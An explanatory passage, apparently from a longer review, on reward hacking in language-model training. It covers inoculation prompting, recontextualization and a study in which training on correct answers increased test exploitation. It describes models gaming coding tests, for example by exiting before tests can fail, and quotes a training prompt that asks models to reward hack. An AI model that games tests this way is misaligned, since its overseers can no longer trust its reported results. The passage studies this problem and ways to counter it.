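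*Shallow Beliefs* gives an example of such a prompt. The prompt tells the model that some training environments may be vulnerable, and describes exploits such as ending a program before its tests can fail. It then says, "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity," and explains that doing so helps the developers understand their environments and, in this case, counts as helpful, aligned behaviour.

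The update rule for the rubbish-collecting robot suggests one reason why this might work. When the robot had a 20% chance of picking up the rubbish and received a reward of 1, its log-odds rose by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If a request has already made an exploit 95% likely, the same reward raises the log-odds by only 0.05, so training should push the model less towards exploiting tests in general. This is only a rough picture, because a language model has billions of weights instead of one.

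*Countdown-Code* tested inoculation prompting on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The training prompts hinted at the loophole, and both models exploited it nearly 100% of the time. Without the hint, the exploits almost disappeared. The paper concludes that the behaviour depended on the prompt and had not become deeply ingrained. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that the technique also reduced the wider misbehaviour of models that had learned to exploit its production coding environments.

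The technique does not correct the reward. The model still practises the exploit, so it may become good at it, and a prompt in ordinary use that resembles the request might bring the exploit back. The model also does not learn from the reward how to do the task properly while it is exploiting the loophole.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to keep more of the useful signal by labelling training examples according to how they were evaluated. The model can then learn how behaviour should differ under weaker and stronger evaluation, and developers can use the label for stronger evaluation to ask for better behaviour. The paper presents two deliberately small experiments as initial evidence that the labels can steer a model.

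### When correct answers teach a bad habit

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) found that training a model only on correct answers can increase exploitation. They asked GPT-4o-mini to solve coding problems under a prompt that encouraged it to exploit incorrect tests. They generated ten attempts at each problem, selected attempts that did not exploit the tests and filtered the results again. They then trained models on the remaining 146 examples without the encouraging prompt.

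After this training, GPT-4o exploited tests more often than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates, exploited them less often. But every model exploited tests more often than it did after standard training, which kept the prompt that produced the answers.

The most likely explanation is that the models also learned from the reasoning that came before the answers. In half of the reasoning traces, the model mentioned a test case. In 32% it stated an intention to pass the tests, and in 20% it identified one of the tests as incorrect. Training on these traces taught the models to think about the tests even when nobody had asked them to, and some models then exploited the tests. Subtler remnants of the original prompt could also explain part of the effect, but the effect appeared in models other than the one that wrote the examples, so it probably does not depend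 on quirks of that model. Turner thinks the result supports the view that reward reinforces the thinking behind an action as well as the action.

Some readers suspected that exploits had slipped through the filter. Azarbal and colleagues replied that they had checked many of the examples by hand and removed two or three that the automatic judge had missed. They also saw the effect in a multiple-choice version, which needed no judge. They agreed that training on the answers without the reasoning would be a valuable further test.

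Another reader objected to the claim that the correct answers produced nearly as much exploitation as standard training on nothing but exploits. The standard training still included the prompt that encouraged exploits. This amounts to inoculation prompting, which should keep the exploits from spreading, so the comparison makes the correct answers look worse than they would against training on exploits without the prompt.

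Both results suggest that it matters how the prompt used to produce an answer differs from the prompt paired with it in training. Inoculation prompting makes the training prompt more permissive than the prompts in ordinary use. The experiment with correct answers did the reverse, producing answers under a permissive prompt and training on them under a neutral one. Azarbal also describes a remedy, *recontextualization*, which produces answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and then reinforces them under one that tolerates it. The model thus learns to behave well even when its instructions allow misbehaviour.

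Any of these methods could reduce exploitation simply by making a model worse at its task. *Steering RL Training*, which compares several of them, therefore counts a method as successful only if a model trained with a loophole exploits tests no more often than one trained without a loophole, and performs at least as well.

### Which error each remedy addresses

Asking questions and learning from people's behaviour can correct an assistant's mistaken beliefs about what they want. This helps when the assistant buys apples because it is wrong about what H likes. It helps much less when the assistant aims for approval, because it can use H's answers to find out what H will check. An assistance game avoids this problem by assuming that the machine already aims at whatever the person wants, but designers can't assume this about a system that acquires its aim through training.

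Current-rule and belief-based rewards address errors of attitude, but only in agents that plan by an objective their designers can write down. Regret-based training, better graders and inoculation prompting address these errors in trained networks by changing which targets or habits training strengthens. Correcting attitude is not enough, because an honest assistant would still need to learn that H prefers oranges. Conservatism, myopia, risk aversion and quantilization don't correct either kind of error, but they can limit the harm from both.

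Only a few of these remedies have been tried on frontier models. Anthropic has removed exploitable computer-use tasks from its future training runs and has tested inoculation prompting in its production coding environments. Zhong and colleagues let GPT-5 and o3 ask for a human, which changed the test rather than the models. Azarbal and colleagues used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now well behind the frontier. The evidence for current-rule agents, belief-based rewards and regret-based training comes from theorems, grids and small mazes.
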